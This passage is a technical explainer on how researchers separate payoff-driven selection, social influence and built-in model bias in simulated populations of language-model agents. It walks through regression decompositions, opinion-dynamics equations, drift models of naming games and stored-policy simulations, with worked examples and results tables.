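Even when the first term is too large to be due to chance, the trait may not have caused the difference in the number of copies. In the token market, the covariance between accuracy and number of copies must have been negative overall, although only token use cost the agents money.

If the researcher has measured both traits, a regression can help to separate them. The biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold introduced this method in 1983. It fits the equation

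copies = a + b₁ × accuracy + b₂ × tokens,

where b₁ measures how the number of copies varies with accuracy among agents that use equally many tokens. In the token market, b₁ should be close to zero and b₂ negative. The estimates would be imprecise, because the two traits had a correlation of 0.81 among the agents in that market, which makes the standard errors about 1.7 times as large as they would be for unrelated traits. The method also fails if the trait that really mattered is one that nobody measured.

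A different problem arises when the language model chooses whom to copy, because its preference for cooperative-sounding text can look like selection for cooperation. Suppose all four agents in the first example earned the same payoff, but newcomers could pick any strategy to learn from, and the model copied the most cooperative one twice and the least cooperative one never. The first term would be +0.15, although payoffs played no part.

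Here too a regression on logged data can help, if payoffs (π) vary among agents with the same trait:

w = a + b × π + c × z + remainder.

The coefficient b shows how much payoff matters for a given level of cooperation, and c shows how much the model favours cooperation at a given payoff. The covariance then splits exactly:

Cov(w, z) = b × Cov(π, z) + c × Var(z).

Only the first part is selection. When a fixed rule chooses the parents, as in the market, c should be near zero apart from chance and any error from fitting a straight line to the rule. A large c in a simulation where the model chooses the parents would suggest a preference in the model, or some other feature of cooperative strategies that makes them more likely to be copied.

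### Opinion changes between two agents

The Price equation needs parents and copies. In simulations where no agent dies or reproduces, and agents only change their behaviour after reading what others did, a researcher can only fit an equation to the changes themselves. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) developed such an equation for conversations. It has no payoffs, but it addresses the similar question of whether two agents who end up agreeing persuaded each other or the model moved both of them to the same opinion.

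Two agents running on the same model discuss a statement such as "Climate change is an important problem to address". Each first receives an opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and +2 (strongly agree), as a short monologue written by another instance of the model. The agents then exchange three-sentence messages for five rounds. After each round, both agents rate how far they agree with the statement and with its negation, but they do not remember these questions afterwards. Each rating is the average of the possible answers, weighted by the probability the model gives to each.

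The expected change in an agent's opinion x is a sum of four pulls:

α × (x_other − x) + β_topic × (±b − x) + β_agree × (a − x) + β_anchor × (x_first − x).

- Interaction (α) pulls the agent towards the other agent's current opinion.
- Topic bias pulls it towards b, the model's own position on the topic. The sign of b flips when the statement is negated.
- Agreement bias pulls it towards a, which does not flip. A model with this bias tends to agree with a statement and also with its opposite.
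- Anchoring pulls the agent that speaks second towards the opinion its partner held at the start.

In the 2026 revision, each pull also fades during the discussion in proportion to e^(−t/τ), where t is the round and a larger τ means slower fading.

The design can separate these pulls. Brockers and colleagues ran 25 discussions for each of the 25 combinations of starting opinions. When both agents start at −2, the interaction term is zero, so if both move towards +2, a bias must have moved them. The negated statements separate the other two biases. If agents end at +1.5 on a statement and −0.5 on its negation, half the difference (1.0) reflects their position on the topic, and the average (0.5) reflects a tendency to agree.

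### What moved the opinions

The revised study covers six models and twelve topics, from vaccination and the shape of the Earth to whether pizza is better than sushi. DolphinMixtral is a version of Mixtral that its developers fine-tuned to give more varied opinions. The table gives the median estimate of each coefficient across all topics.

| Model | Interaction | Topic bias | Agreement bias | Anchoring |
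|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.029 | 0.022 | −0.036 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.037 | 0.063 | −0.015 | −0.035 |
| DolphinMixtral | 0.014 | 0.036 | 0.010 | −0.002 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.025 | 0.040 | 0.019 | −0.015 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.000 | −0.013 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.004 | 0.002 | −0.001 | −0.007 |

A coefficient alone doesn't show how much a pull contributed, because the contribution also depends on how far the agent was from the point pulling it and how quickly the pull faded. Brockers and colleagues therefore calculated standardised effect sizes by multiplying each coefficient by the standard deviation of its predictor and dividing by the standard deviation of the observed opinion changes. By this measure, topic bias was generally the strongest influence, and interaction tended to exceed it only for GPT-4o mini and Grok. Agreement bias was about as strong as the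 other two for Llama and close to zero for GPT-4o mini and Grok, while Qwen tended to disagree.

They also tested how well each term alone predicts opinion changes. Topic bias predicted them best for all six models, so an equation with only the model's own position would explain much of what happened in these conversations.

The result for GPT-4o mini and Grok supports only limited conclusions. Their opinions changed the least, and Brockers and colleagues note that interaction has a larger share partly because the biases are so small. For Grok, the 95% interval for the interaction coefficient extends down to about zero. The two models also differ from the others in ways besides ability, such as how their developers trained them and where they run. None of the six is a reasoning model, so the results may not apply to the strongest current systems.

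The negative anchoring coefficients are also hard to interpret. Taken literally, they mean that the second speaker moves away from its partner's initial opinion. But in the first round, the partner's initial opinion is also its current one, so anchoring and interaction have the same predictor for the second speaker. A negative value may therefore mean only that second speakers respond less to their partners than first speakers do. This would fit the finding that anchoring predicts very little on its own, despite its apparently large effect.

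Topic attractors mostly matched common sense. They were between 1.8 and 2.0 on climate change for Llama, Qwen, Mixtral and GPT-4o mini, and close to zero on pizza against sushi for most models. They also generally resembled the opinions that models gave when asked directly, without a monologue or discussion, but the two can differ sharply. When asked directly, Llama leaned towards agreeing that social media has a positive impact (0.78) and that humans have free will (0.86), while its estimated attractors were −1.93 and −1.99. One possible reason is that Llama's agreement bias pulls so strongly towards "agree" that the fit needs an extreme topic attractor to balance it.

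Some defaults were strong enough to interfere with the setup. When asked to write a monologue against vaccination, Llama sometimes replied that it does not promote such views, and the resulting agent began at 1.99 instead of −2. The equation uses measured opinions, so it doesn't count this agent as a sceptic who changed its mind. But such failures leave little data on how agents with extreme opinions behave.

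### Testing the decomposition

Brockers and colleagues checked their method with a parameter-recovery test. They generated artificial data from the equation with known coefficients, then fitted the equation to these data and recovered the coefficients in several scenarios. When they left an effect out of the artificial data, the fit estimated its strength as near zero. The test is useful for any decomposition, because two terms that are too similar would produce wrong or very uncertain estimates even with perfect data. It can't show that language models follow the equation, though, since the artificial agents do so by construction.

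For one model, Llama, they also doubled the number of discussions or rounds, changed the prior assumptions of the fit and reworded the question about opinions. The estimates changed little.

Changes to the equation and topics had larger effects. The 2025 version of the study covered three topics and assumed that biases do not fade. In that version, agreement bias had the strongest effect on DolphinMixtral, and interaction lost about 96% of its strength after one round. In the revised version, agreement bias was moderate and interaction lost about 30% per round. The division between interaction and bias therefore depends on which terms a researcher includes and how the equation lets them change over time. A close fit does not show which version is right.

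A stronger test is to change the model's default and check whether the right coefficient moves. Brockers and colleagues took Telegram messages about climate change and had GPT-4o mini rate the opinion in each. They then fine-tuned five copies of Mixtral, each on 725 messages expressing one of the five opinion levels. To analyse the discussions, they allowed a separate topic attractor for each starting opinion.

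For agents that began by strongly disagreeing that climate change is important, the attractor moved from 1.29 in the original Mixtral to −0.28 after fine-tuning. This is good evidence that the topic term reflects something about the model and not only the effects of the conversation. But agents trained and instructed to disagree strongly still moved most of the way to neutral.

The interaction coefficient also rose, from 0.045 to 0.119, but the effect faded faster. By the estimated fading rates, interaction was about equally strong in the two versions one round later. (These values come from an equation for climate change alone, so they are not comparable with those in the table.)

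### Adding a payoff term

Interaction in this equation is not selection. An agent moves towards its partner's opinion by the same fraction of the gap whoever the partner is, so the equation treats social influence as payoff-blind. To apply it to an evolutionary simulation in which agents read about their peers' results, a researcher could add a term that depends on payoffs:

expected change = α × (x_other − x) + γ × (π_other − π) × (x_other − x) + β × (b − x).

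Here x is now a trait such as the share donated, π is a payoff, and the last term stands for all the model's biases. If γ is positive, agents move further towards a peer that has earned more than they have, and if γ is zero, they copy regardless of payoff.

For example, let α = 0.2, γ = 0.1, β = 0.1 and b = 70%. An agent that donates 40% meets a peer that donates 60% and has earned two units more. Ordinary social influence raises the agent's donations by 4 percentage points, the payoff difference by another 4 and the model's bias by 3, for a total of 11. If the peer had earned two units less than the agent, the payoff term would be −4 and the total would be 3. The 8-point difference between the two cases is due to payoffs.

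Logs from an ordinary run may not be enough to estimate γ. If generous peers always earn more, an agent that becomes more generous after meeting one could be responding to the peer's generosity, to its success, or to the model's own bias. Brockers and colleagues avoided a similar problem by combining every starting opinion with every other. A researcher could likewise show agents invented payoffs, combining every payoff difference with every pair of traits. Five levels of the agent's own trait, five of the peer's and three payoff differences make 75 combinations, or 1,875 single decisions with 25 repetitions of each.

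Such an experiment would suit the simulation by Gupta and colleagues, which has no separate copying rule to switch off. The invented results would have to resemble those in the real simulation, because a model may respond strongly to an implausibly large difference in earnings and not at all to a small one.

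## Is a population's agreement more than chance?

In some simulations, every agent ends up with the same strategy or convention. Populations of language-model agents can reach full agreement even when no agent has a preference, so agreement alone is not evidence that the winning strategy or convention earned more or that the model preferred it.

### How agents without preferences come to agree

Researchers often study agreement in populations with the naming game, which goes back to work by Luc Steels in 1995. Agents meet in random pairs and have to settle on a name for an object. *Strategies for fast convergence in semiotic dynamics* describes the classical version, in which each agent starts with an empty list of names. If the hearer's list contains the name the speaker uses, both agents delete all their other names. Otherwise, the hearer adds the name to its list. The population ends up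 using only one name, even though all names work equally well.

In Tanaka's version, each agent is a language model that sees up to ten labels from earlier interactions and chooses one of three meaningless strings, such as "hdsad". The agents receive no reward and no instruction to agree. The first speaker has no earlier labels to see, so its choice is arbitrary. Its listener then has that label in memory and becomes more likely to say it to a later partner. The effect of these early random choices can build up until the whole population uses one label. Populations of 24 GPT-4o agents settled on each of the three labels in at least one run.

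### Tanaka's model step by step

Tanaka describes this process with a mathematical model called Quantized Simplex Gossip. It has N agents and K labels. Each agent has a belief, which is a list of K probabilities, one for each label. In the neutral version, every agent starts with a probability of 1/K for every label. The following steps then repeat:

1. The program picks a speaker and a listener at random.
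2. The speaker draws m labels at random according to its belief. The message is the share of each label among these draws.
3. The listener moves towards the message: new belief = (1 − α) × old belief + α × message.

The adaptation rate α lies between 0 and 1. At α = 1, the listener forgets its old belief and simply copies the message.

Suppose ten agents choose between labels A and B, with α = 0.2 and m = 1. If the first speaker says A, its listener's probability of saying A rises from 50% to 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 100% = 60%. The population's average rises to 51%, so the next speaker is slightly more likely to say A than B. Over many runs, A has no advantage, because the first speaker was equally likely to say B. But within a single run, the average drifts randomly until it gets close to 0% or 100%, where almost every message is the same.

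For comparison, Tanaka considers speakers that send their full belief instead of a random sample. A listener at 50% then receives a message of 50% and doesn't change, so a population that starts undecided stays undecided. If agents start with different beliefs, they move closer together, but the average doesn't tend to rise or fall. Real agents can't exchange beliefs this way, but the comparison removes only the random draw in step 2, so that draw must be what breaks the tie between the labels.

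### Three predictions

Tanaka measures agreement by the polarisation U, which is the sum of the squares of the labels' average probabilities. U is 1/K when the population is evenly divided and 1 when everyone uses the same label. In the example, U starts at 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the first message raises it to 0.51² + 0.49² = 0.5002, whichever label the speaker says. In general, from an even start,

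expected rise in U per interaction = α² × (1 − 1/K) / (m × N²).

N is squared because each message changes only one of N beliefs, and U depends on the square of the resulting change in the average. Doubling the population cuts the early rise to a quarter. Having speakers send two labels instead of one cuts it to half, because the two labels sometimes differ and cancel out.

The second prediction concerns the time to consensus. Tanaka uses a mean-field approximation, which assumes that all agents hold similar beliefs throughout the run. The number of interactions before U reaches a threshold U* is then about

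(m × N² / α²) × ln[(1 − 1/K) / (1 − U*)].

With a threshold of 0.9, the ten agents in the example need about 4,000 interactions, and twenty agents would need about 16,000. Researchers often count in rounds of N interactions, so that each agent listens about once per round. Consensus time in rounds grows in proportion to N, from about 400 rounds for ten agents to about 800 for twenty.

The third prediction is about what happens when speakers lean slightly towards one label. Let h be the strength of this lean, so that a speaker whose belief in A is p says A with probability

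p × e^h / (p × e^h + 1 − p).

At h = 0.02, an undecided speaker says A 50.5% of the time. If there are two labels and an even start, the probability that A wins is approximately

1 / (1 + e^(−m × N × h / α)).

A lean pushes in the same direction in every interaction, while random draws partly cancel out, more fully in a larger population. A higher α gives each random draw more influence, which makes the same lean less decisive. The table shows how often A would win with h = 0.02 and m = 1.

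| Number of agents | α = 0.2 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 52% |
| 8 | 69% | 60% |
| 10 | 73% | 62% |
| 24 | 92% | 77% |
| 50 | 99% | 92% |
| 800 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Bias begins to outweigh luck at about N = α / (m × h), which is 10 agents for α = 0.2. With 8 agents, the favoured label still loses almost a third of the runs. With 800, a bias of half a percentage point decides nearly every run. A researcher questioning undecided agents one at a time would need about 38,000 answers to distinguish 50.5% clearly from 50%.

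### Tests with GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5

Tanaka tested the first two predictions in populations of nine sizes, from 2 to 32 agents. All agents in a population ran on the same model, either GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5, and Tanaka did five runs for each size and model. The agents chose among three labels, speakers sent one label at a time, and each run lasted 30 rounds. Once per round, the program prompted every agent for a label and used the answers to estimate U, without adding them to any agent's memory. Tanaka counted a population as having reached consensus when U reached 0.9.

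For both models, the early rise in U was roughly proportional to 1/N², and consensus time was roughly proportional to N². The formula for U over time also fitted the runs at every population size with a single value of α for each model. In a separate test, four GPT-4o agents chose among ten labels, and speakers sent m labels at a time, with m between one and four. The early rise in U was close to the predicted 1/m.

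However, Tanaka chose α to fit the curves and did not measure it independently. The results therefore support the predicted effects of population size and message size, but not the predicted speed of agreement. A stricter test would measure how much one message changes a single agent's choices, then use that to predict how quickly a population agrees.

A rough calculation suggests that such a test could fail. Once an agent's memory is full, each new label replaces one of the ten stored there, so an agent that answered in proportion to its memory would have an α of about 0.1. By the formula, eight such agents would need about 1,500 rounds to agree. To agree within the experiment's 30 rounds, they would need an α of at least 0.7. Real agents probably don't answer in proportion to their memories.

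The consensus times are also less reliable for the smallest and largest populations. Two agents choosing at random among three labels match a third of the time, and each match looks like perfect agreement. Tanaka counted only runs that also ended above the threshold, which removes some of these chance matches but can bias the results for large populations. By the formula, 32 agents need about 61 rounds even at α = 1, twice the length of the runs, although Tanaka notes that real consensus is faster than the formula when α is that high. If this filter excluded slow runs, large populations would seem to agree faster than they do. Tanaka acknowledges that the estimates of U are noisy and relies on overall trends instead of exact values.

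A conference version, *Memetic Drift in Multi-Agent LLMs*, adds a more realistic task in which agents choose between city budget plans. It calls the model "a minimal null model", meaning that it describes what to expect if only chance decides the winner.

### Why the speed of agreement is a weak test of chance

Under neutral copying, the total number of interactions needed to reach consensus also grows with N², where N is the population size. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) gives the number per individual as proportional to N, and there are N individuals. A researcher might therefore try to recognise drift by timing how fast populations of different sizes agree.

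But consensus times can grow at other rates even when no label has an advantage. In the classical naming game, the number of interactions needed for consensus grows as N^1.5. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026), De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues kept most of the classical rules but let a language model decide whether the listener accepts a name. They found average exponents between 1.28 and 1.61 for three models in populations of 50 to 150 agents. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) describes another language-model naming game, in which populations of different sizes, up to 200 agents, agreed in a similar number of rounds. This corresponds to an exponent of about 1.

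Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, used almost the same prompt as Tanaka but put three models from one family into each population. At the start, they filled every agent's memory with a label assigned to its model. When they increased the population from 3 to 24 agents, the number of interactions needed for consensus rose 14- to 19-fold, whereas growth proportional to the square of the population size would have been 64-fold. Because the starting conditions differ from Tanaka's, this is not a direct replication.

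The study also found a likely reason for fast agreement, which is that agents exaggerate the majority in their memory. If a label makes up a share s of an agent's memory and there are two labels, the agent says it with probability

s + w × s × (1 − s) × (2s − 1).

At w = 0, the agent says each label exactly as often as it appears in memory. Minegishi and colleagues estimated w for nine models with public weights and got values from 0.22 to 3.44. At the highest value, an agent whose memory is 60% A says A 77% of the time. Within a model family, larger models had higher values.

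Even a slight exaggeration can matter more than sampling noise. In an extension of the model, Tanaka has speakers sharpen their beliefs before drawing a label, by raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling. At T = 0.8, a belief of 60% becomes 62%. The ratio between this push towards the majority and the push from sampling noise is

(m × N / α) × |1/T − 1|.

With α = 0.2 and m = 1, the ratio is 1.25 × N, so the push towards the majority is stronger at any population size.

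Following the majority speeds up agreement but favours no particular label. If the K labels start out equal, each should still win 1/K of the runs, because swapping their names would change nothing. Winner counts can therefore test for chance even when the timing predictions fail.

An uneven start is harder to interpret. If 8 of 12 agents begin with A, neutral copying predicts that A will win two thirds of runs. Agents that follow the majority would make A win more often than that, and larger populations would strengthen the effect. A researcher who used the neutral rule could mistake this for a preference for A or an effect of payoffs. Starting with equal shares avoids the problem.

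### Counting winners at several population sizes

A test for chance should therefore start many runs with equal shares of each label, count how often each label wins, and repeat this at several population sizes. If only chance decides the winner, each label's share of wins should stay near 1/K at every size. If the agents slightly favour one label, Tanaka's model predicts that that label's share of wins will grow with the population.

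Tanaka did this with GPT-4o and the labels "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents, but Cat won consistently with 800. An experiment with only 8 agents could easily have missed GPT-4o's bias toward Cat, and the results with 800 could not have shown whether that bias was weak or strong.

Large populations need fewer runs, but each run takes longer. In the example with h = 0.02 and α = 0.2, a researcher would need about 50 runs with 8 agents to have an 80% chance of detecting the lean. With 50 agents, six runs would usually be enough, because the same label would win all six by chance only 3% of the time. But each could take up to 39 times as many interactions, so 50 runs with the small population may well require fewer interactions in total.

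Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used population size in a similar way in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, with simulated agents based on GPT-4o's measured choices. When all agents could meet, "she" nearly always beat "he". When each agent could meet only four others, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and all runs with 100,000. They concluded that the reversal could not be explained by chance, since it became more consistent in larger populations.

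The share of wins doesn't always rise steadily with population size. Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, found that group size strongly affects how such populations behave. In the experiments of Minegishi and colleagues with three Gemma 4 models, the largest model's label won 64% of runs with 3 agents, 52% with 6, 55% with 12 and 69% with 24, averaged over four memory lengths. With 144 runs at each size, all four shares are well above the 33% expected by chance, but they don't show the steady rise that Tanaka's formula predicts for a fixed lean. One possible reason is that the advantage came from how the largest model used its memory rather than from a preference for the label.

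Minegishi and colleagues could separate these two explanations because they rotated the labels among the models. If agents had favored the string "fmhja" itself, that preference would have helped whichever model had the label in a given run. The same precaution would help in evolutionary simulations with named strategies. If "Collective" strategies win under that name but lose when the researcher calls them "Type B", the name is affecting the result.

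### Consistent winners without payoffs

Cat prevailed in Tanaka's large populations even though using it earned no payoff, so its advantage came from a model default and not from selection. Varying population size can show that something other than chance favours an outcome, but not whether payoffs are responsible.

The mixed populations of Minegishi and colleagues are an even clearer example because the labels had no meaning. In populations of 12 Claude Opus 5 agents and 12 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents, Opus's label won 39 of 48 runs. If both labels had an equal chance of winning, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 15 times in a million. GPT-5's label won 32 of 48 runs against GPT-5 Mini's (p = 0.029). This evidence is weaker, especially because some runs shared the same labels and were not fully independent. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that larger models win because they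 follow the majority in their memory more consistently, so they keep their own label longer while the smaller models change theirs.

Populations can also agree consistently on something false. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that with four of the eight models tested, populations reliably came to agree on false claims, however the researchers connected the agents. The study attributes the outcomes to the wording of the prompts and to each model's own bias in updating its opinions. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* describes a related theory in which a collective bias appears once the agents' tendency to conform passes a threshold that depends on the model's initial bias and the amount of noise in the debate.

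One simple check is to look at what agents choose before they have heard from any others. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026) includes such a first-round test, which shows what the prompt and the model produce without interaction. But this test can miss a very small bias, or one that appears only after agents have something in memory.

In an evolutionary simulation, a population-size sweep measures only the combined effect of payoffs and the model's own bias. Suppose the model's bias favours cooperation with a strength of 0.03 and payoffs favour defection with a strength of 0.01, leaving a net bias of 0.02 towards cooperation. With α = 0.2, cooperation would win 69% of runs with 8 agents and nearly all runs with 800, even though cooperators earn less. A researcher who attributed this result to payoffs would get the direction of their effect wrong.

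Neutral controls, in which copying ignores payoffs, could reveal the mistake if they were run at the same population sizes. With 8 agents, cooperation would win 77% of the control runs, so payoffs must have reduced its chances. With 800 agents, cooperation would win practically every run in both conditions, so the comparison wouldn't show the effect of payoffs. The comparison works better at a size where neither condition has a near-certain winner. With 16 agents, cooperation would win 83% of runs when copying depended on payoffs and 92% when it didn't, and reliably detecting this difference would take over 200 runs of each kind.

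## Can collective results be predicted from one agent's measured choices?

If researchers knew how a single agent would choose in every situation, they could calculate what a population of such agents would do. An agent's first choice, made before it has heard from any other agent, is the easiest to measure, but it can be a poor predictor of what the group will do.

### Neutral agents in biased populations

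In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli (2025) had 24 agents play a version of the naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents pick a name at the same time. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they differ. An agent's prompt lists its last five interactions, including both names and the points, and gives it the goal of maximizing its points. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population.

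The researchers had agents with empty memories choose between "Q" and "M", 5,000 times for Llama 3 and 10,000 times for each other model. They then ran 40 populations of each model until the agents agreed on a name.

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs won by M, out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% | 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% | 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% | 36 |

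No model had a statistically significant preference in its first choice, yet M won every run with two of the models. Claude's 26-to-14 split is a much weaker result, since chance alone would produce one at least as uneven about 8% of the time. Results also varied with the names used. Llama 3 populations chose X over Y and "Alice" over "Bob" in all 40 runs, but F over J in only 24, which is consistent with chance.

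By Tanaka's formula with α = 0.2, even Llama 3.1's lean of 0.8 percentage points towards M would make M win about 98% of runs with 24 agents. But this can't explain the result for Llama 3, whose first choices leaned slightly towards Q.

Ashery and colleagues repeated the Llama 3 experiment with reworded prompts and with random six-character names, partly because the game might have been in the models' training data. They again found biased populations.

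### How the preference appears

To find the source of the bias, the researchers recorded how Llama 3.1 chose after one and two interactions. After one interaction, it nearly always repeated a name that had matched (99.4%) and switched after a mismatch (97.3%). Averaged over the four possible memories, it chose M 48.7% of the time. A forecast based on this second choice would have wrongly picked Q as the winner.

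The preference for M appeared in the third choice. Suppose an agent plays M and its partner plays Q. The agent then switches to Q, but its next partner plays M. With this memory, Llama 3.1 chose M 84.8% of the time. With the two names swapped in the memory, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. A model that treated the names alike would have had the same percentage in both cases. Averaged over the eight most likely memories, Llama 3.1 chose M 56.3% of the time.

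The effect then grows, because agents that choose M more often also match on M more often, and a match makes them repeat the name. The model was biased from the start, but only in its response to certain memories.

This effect also occurs in a model that has not been trained to follow instructions. Using the version of Llama 3.1 without this training, the researchers searched for two random names that the model chose almost equally often at first. By the second choice, it picked one of them 63% of the time.

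### Recording the choice in every memory state

Flint and colleagues, a team that includes all three researchers, measured the model's whole policy, meaning the probability of each choice for every possible memory. They used the same game and payoffs, with two words and a memory of five interactions. Each interaction can go four ways, because the agent and its partner each say one of two words. The number of possible memories is therefore

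1 + 4 + 4² + 4³ + 4⁴ + 4⁵ = 1,365,

where the 1 stands for the empty memory. The points add no further possibilities, because they follow from the words.

For each memory, the researchers gave the model the corresponding prompt and read off its scores for the two words at the point where its answer would begin. A language model calculates such a score, called a logit, for every token it could produce next. The probability of the first word is then

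q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w₁ − w₂)/T)),

where w₁ and w₂ are the scores of the two words and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. Flint and colleagues used T = 0.5. If the first word's score is higher by 0.5, the model chooses that word 73% of the time.

Once the policy has been measured, the simulation can run without the language model. When two agents meet, the program looks up the word probabilities for each agent's memory, uses them to draw a word for each agent, and updates both memories. In a population of 1,000 agents, one round of 1,000 interactions would take 2,000 calls to the model, about as many as measuring the entire policy. The stored policy can produce thousands of runs with very little computation.

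### Checking the stored policy against the model

The method works only if an agent that follows the stored probabilities behaves like the model itself. In the study's preprint, Flint and colleagues tested this with Microsoft's Phi-4, the words "his" and "her", and a memory of three interactions. For each of the 64 full memories, they collected 1,000 ordinary text answers and compared them with the stored probability. The two differed significantly in 4 cases, about as many as chance would produce in 64 tests at the 5% level. The differences were small, and none changed which word the model favoured.

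They then compared whole-population results from the stored policies with those from direct model runs, using three combinations of model and word pair and various population sizes. The two sets of results were close. However, each comparison used only 50 direct runs, or 20 for Llama 3.1, so the standard error of a winning share can be as large as 7 percentage points, or 11 for Llama 3.1. That is precise enough to detect a large error, such as the wrong word winning, but not a small one.

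### Amplified, created and reversed preferences

The main study covers eleven word pairs and four models: Phi-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and QwQ-32B, a model from the Qwen family. Most of the pairs come from research on social bias, such as "man" and "woman". Flint and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations with 24 agents for each combination and compared the winning word with the model's first choice. They found three patterns:

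- Amplification: the population usually agrees on the word that agents already favoured at first. This happened with "American" and "Mexican", where Mexican was the favoured word.
- Creation: agents have no preference at first, but the population usually agrees on one particular word. With "White" and "African", populations tended to settle on African.
- Reversal: the population usually agrees on the word that agents favoured less at first. With "straight" and "gay", agents leaned towards straight but populations tended to settle on gay.

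These three examples held for both GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, but models often differed. The models' first choices between "her" and "his" were nearly identical, yet populations of Phi-4 and QwQ-32B settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 settled on "his". Llama 3.1 populations almost always chose the same word for a given pair, while GPT-4o populations were only mildly biased.

For comparison, the researchers simulated a minimal naming game with a fixed bias. In this game, an agent that knows both words says the favoured one with a constant probability p, regardless of its history. If p is 50%, each word wins half of the runs, and if p is higher, the favoured word wins more often. The game can therefore amplify a preference, but it can't create or reverse one. Phi-4 came closest to the game's predictions but still differed strongly from them in five of the eleven pairs.

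Tanaka's formula has the same limitation because it also assumes that speakers lean towards a word by a fixed amount. A researcher who measured that lean in speakers with empty memories and used it in the formula would predict the wrong winner whenever a reversal occurs.

### Payoffs that reward agreement

Agents in this game earn points for matching, unlike those in Tanaka's experiments. But the payoffs are the same for both words. If a share s of the population says A, an agent that says A expects to earn

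100 × s − 50 × (1 − s) = 150 × s − 50.

When 60% say A, saying A earns 40 points on average and saying B earns 10. When 60% say B, the advantage reverses. Payoffs therefore favour whichever word is ahead, so they can't be the reason the same word keeps winning from an even start.

A researcher who looks only at the later part of a run could mistake model bias for selection. By then, agents using the winning word earn more because it is already common, and it may have become common through the model's bias.

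### The effect of group size

Flint and colleagues used stored policies to study populations far larger than those in direct experiments. For every model and word pair, one word won more often as the population grew, until it won every run that reached agreement. With GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", "African" won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and nearly all with 1,000.

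This growth is slower than a fixed bias would produce. In Tanaka's formula, the log-odds of winning are proportional to population size, so they should increase tenfold from 10 to 100 agents. Here they increased only about fourfold.

The group size at which one word began to win every time was 2 agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White". These critical sizes come from a finite number of simulations, so "every time" is approximate. A word that wins all 1,000 runs could still have about a 0.3% chance of losing.

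Group size can also change which word is more likely to win. Llama 3.1's preference for "straight" over "gay" reversed only in populations of at least six. In a very small group, the first few choices quickly fill everyone's memory, so the winner mostly reflects what agents choose with empty memories. In a larger group, agents spend longer with mixed memories, and their responses to those memories have more influence on the winner. In a City St George's news release about the study, the researchers therefore recommend testing a range of group sizes.

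The time to agreement also differed from what drift predicts. In mid-sized populations, the typical number of rounds grew only with the logarithm of population size, not in proportion to population size. Above the critical size, the number of rounds levelled off.

### Equations for a very large population

Flint and colleagues also used the stored policy to build a mean-field model, which describes an infinitely large population where anyone can meet anyone and chance averages out. The model tracks the share of agents in each of the 1,365 memory states. If x_k is the share in state k, then

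dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ × xⱼ × P_k(i, j).

The first term is there because every interaction changes an agent's memory, so agents leave state k as they interact. The double sum counts the agents that enter it. An agent in state i meets an agent in state j with probability xᵢ × xⱼ, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then ends up in state k. (An agent whose memory stays the same counts as leaving and entering again.)

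P_k(i, j) comes directly from the stored policy. Write q(i) for the probability that an agent in state i says A. The agent's new memory depends on both words:

| The agent says | Its partner says | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | q(i) × q(j) |
| A | B | q(i) × (1 − q(j)) |
| B | A | (1 − q(i)) × q(j) |
| B | B | (1 − q(i)) × (1 − q(j)) |

The agent's memory gains the two words and, if it was already full, loses the oldest interaction. P_k(i, j) is the probability of the row that produces state k, or zero if no row does.

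A researcher predicts the outcome by starting all agents in the empty state and running the equations forward. Populations above the critical size followed these predictions. The equations don't give the critical size, which Flint and colleagues found by simulation, or the odds for a smaller population. For a group of twelve agents, as in the donor game, a researcher would have to simulate the stored policy instead.

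The equations and the simulations use the same stored probabilities, so their agreement shows that the mathematics is right but is not separate evidence about language models. Only the comparison with direct runs provides evidence that real models would behave this way.

### Basins of attraction

A smaller example shows how the whole policy can overrule the first choice. Suppose that agents remember only the last three words they heard:

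- After three As they say A, and after three Bs they say B.
- After two As and one B, they say A 90% of the time.
- After one A and two Bs, they say A 20% of the time.

If a share s of recent words was A, the share among the next words in a very large population will be

next s = s³ + 0.9 × 3s²(1 − s) + 0.2 × 3s(1 − s)².

The share stays constant at 0%, at 100% and at about 36%. It rises to 100% from any starting point above 36% and falls to 0% from any below. The starting points that lead to a given final state form its basin of attraction. Here A has the larger basin, because agents follow a majority of As 90% of the time and a majority of Bs only 80% of the time.

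Suppose that agents with empty memories say A 45% of the time and keep doing so until their memories are full. The share of A then goes from 45% to 47%, 50%, 54% and eventually 100%. The population agrees on A even though its members first leaned towards B. If agents followed the majority 90% of the time, whether it was for A or B, the dividing line would be at 50% and B would win. The first choice still matters because it sets the starting point, but the rest of the policy determines where the dividing line is.

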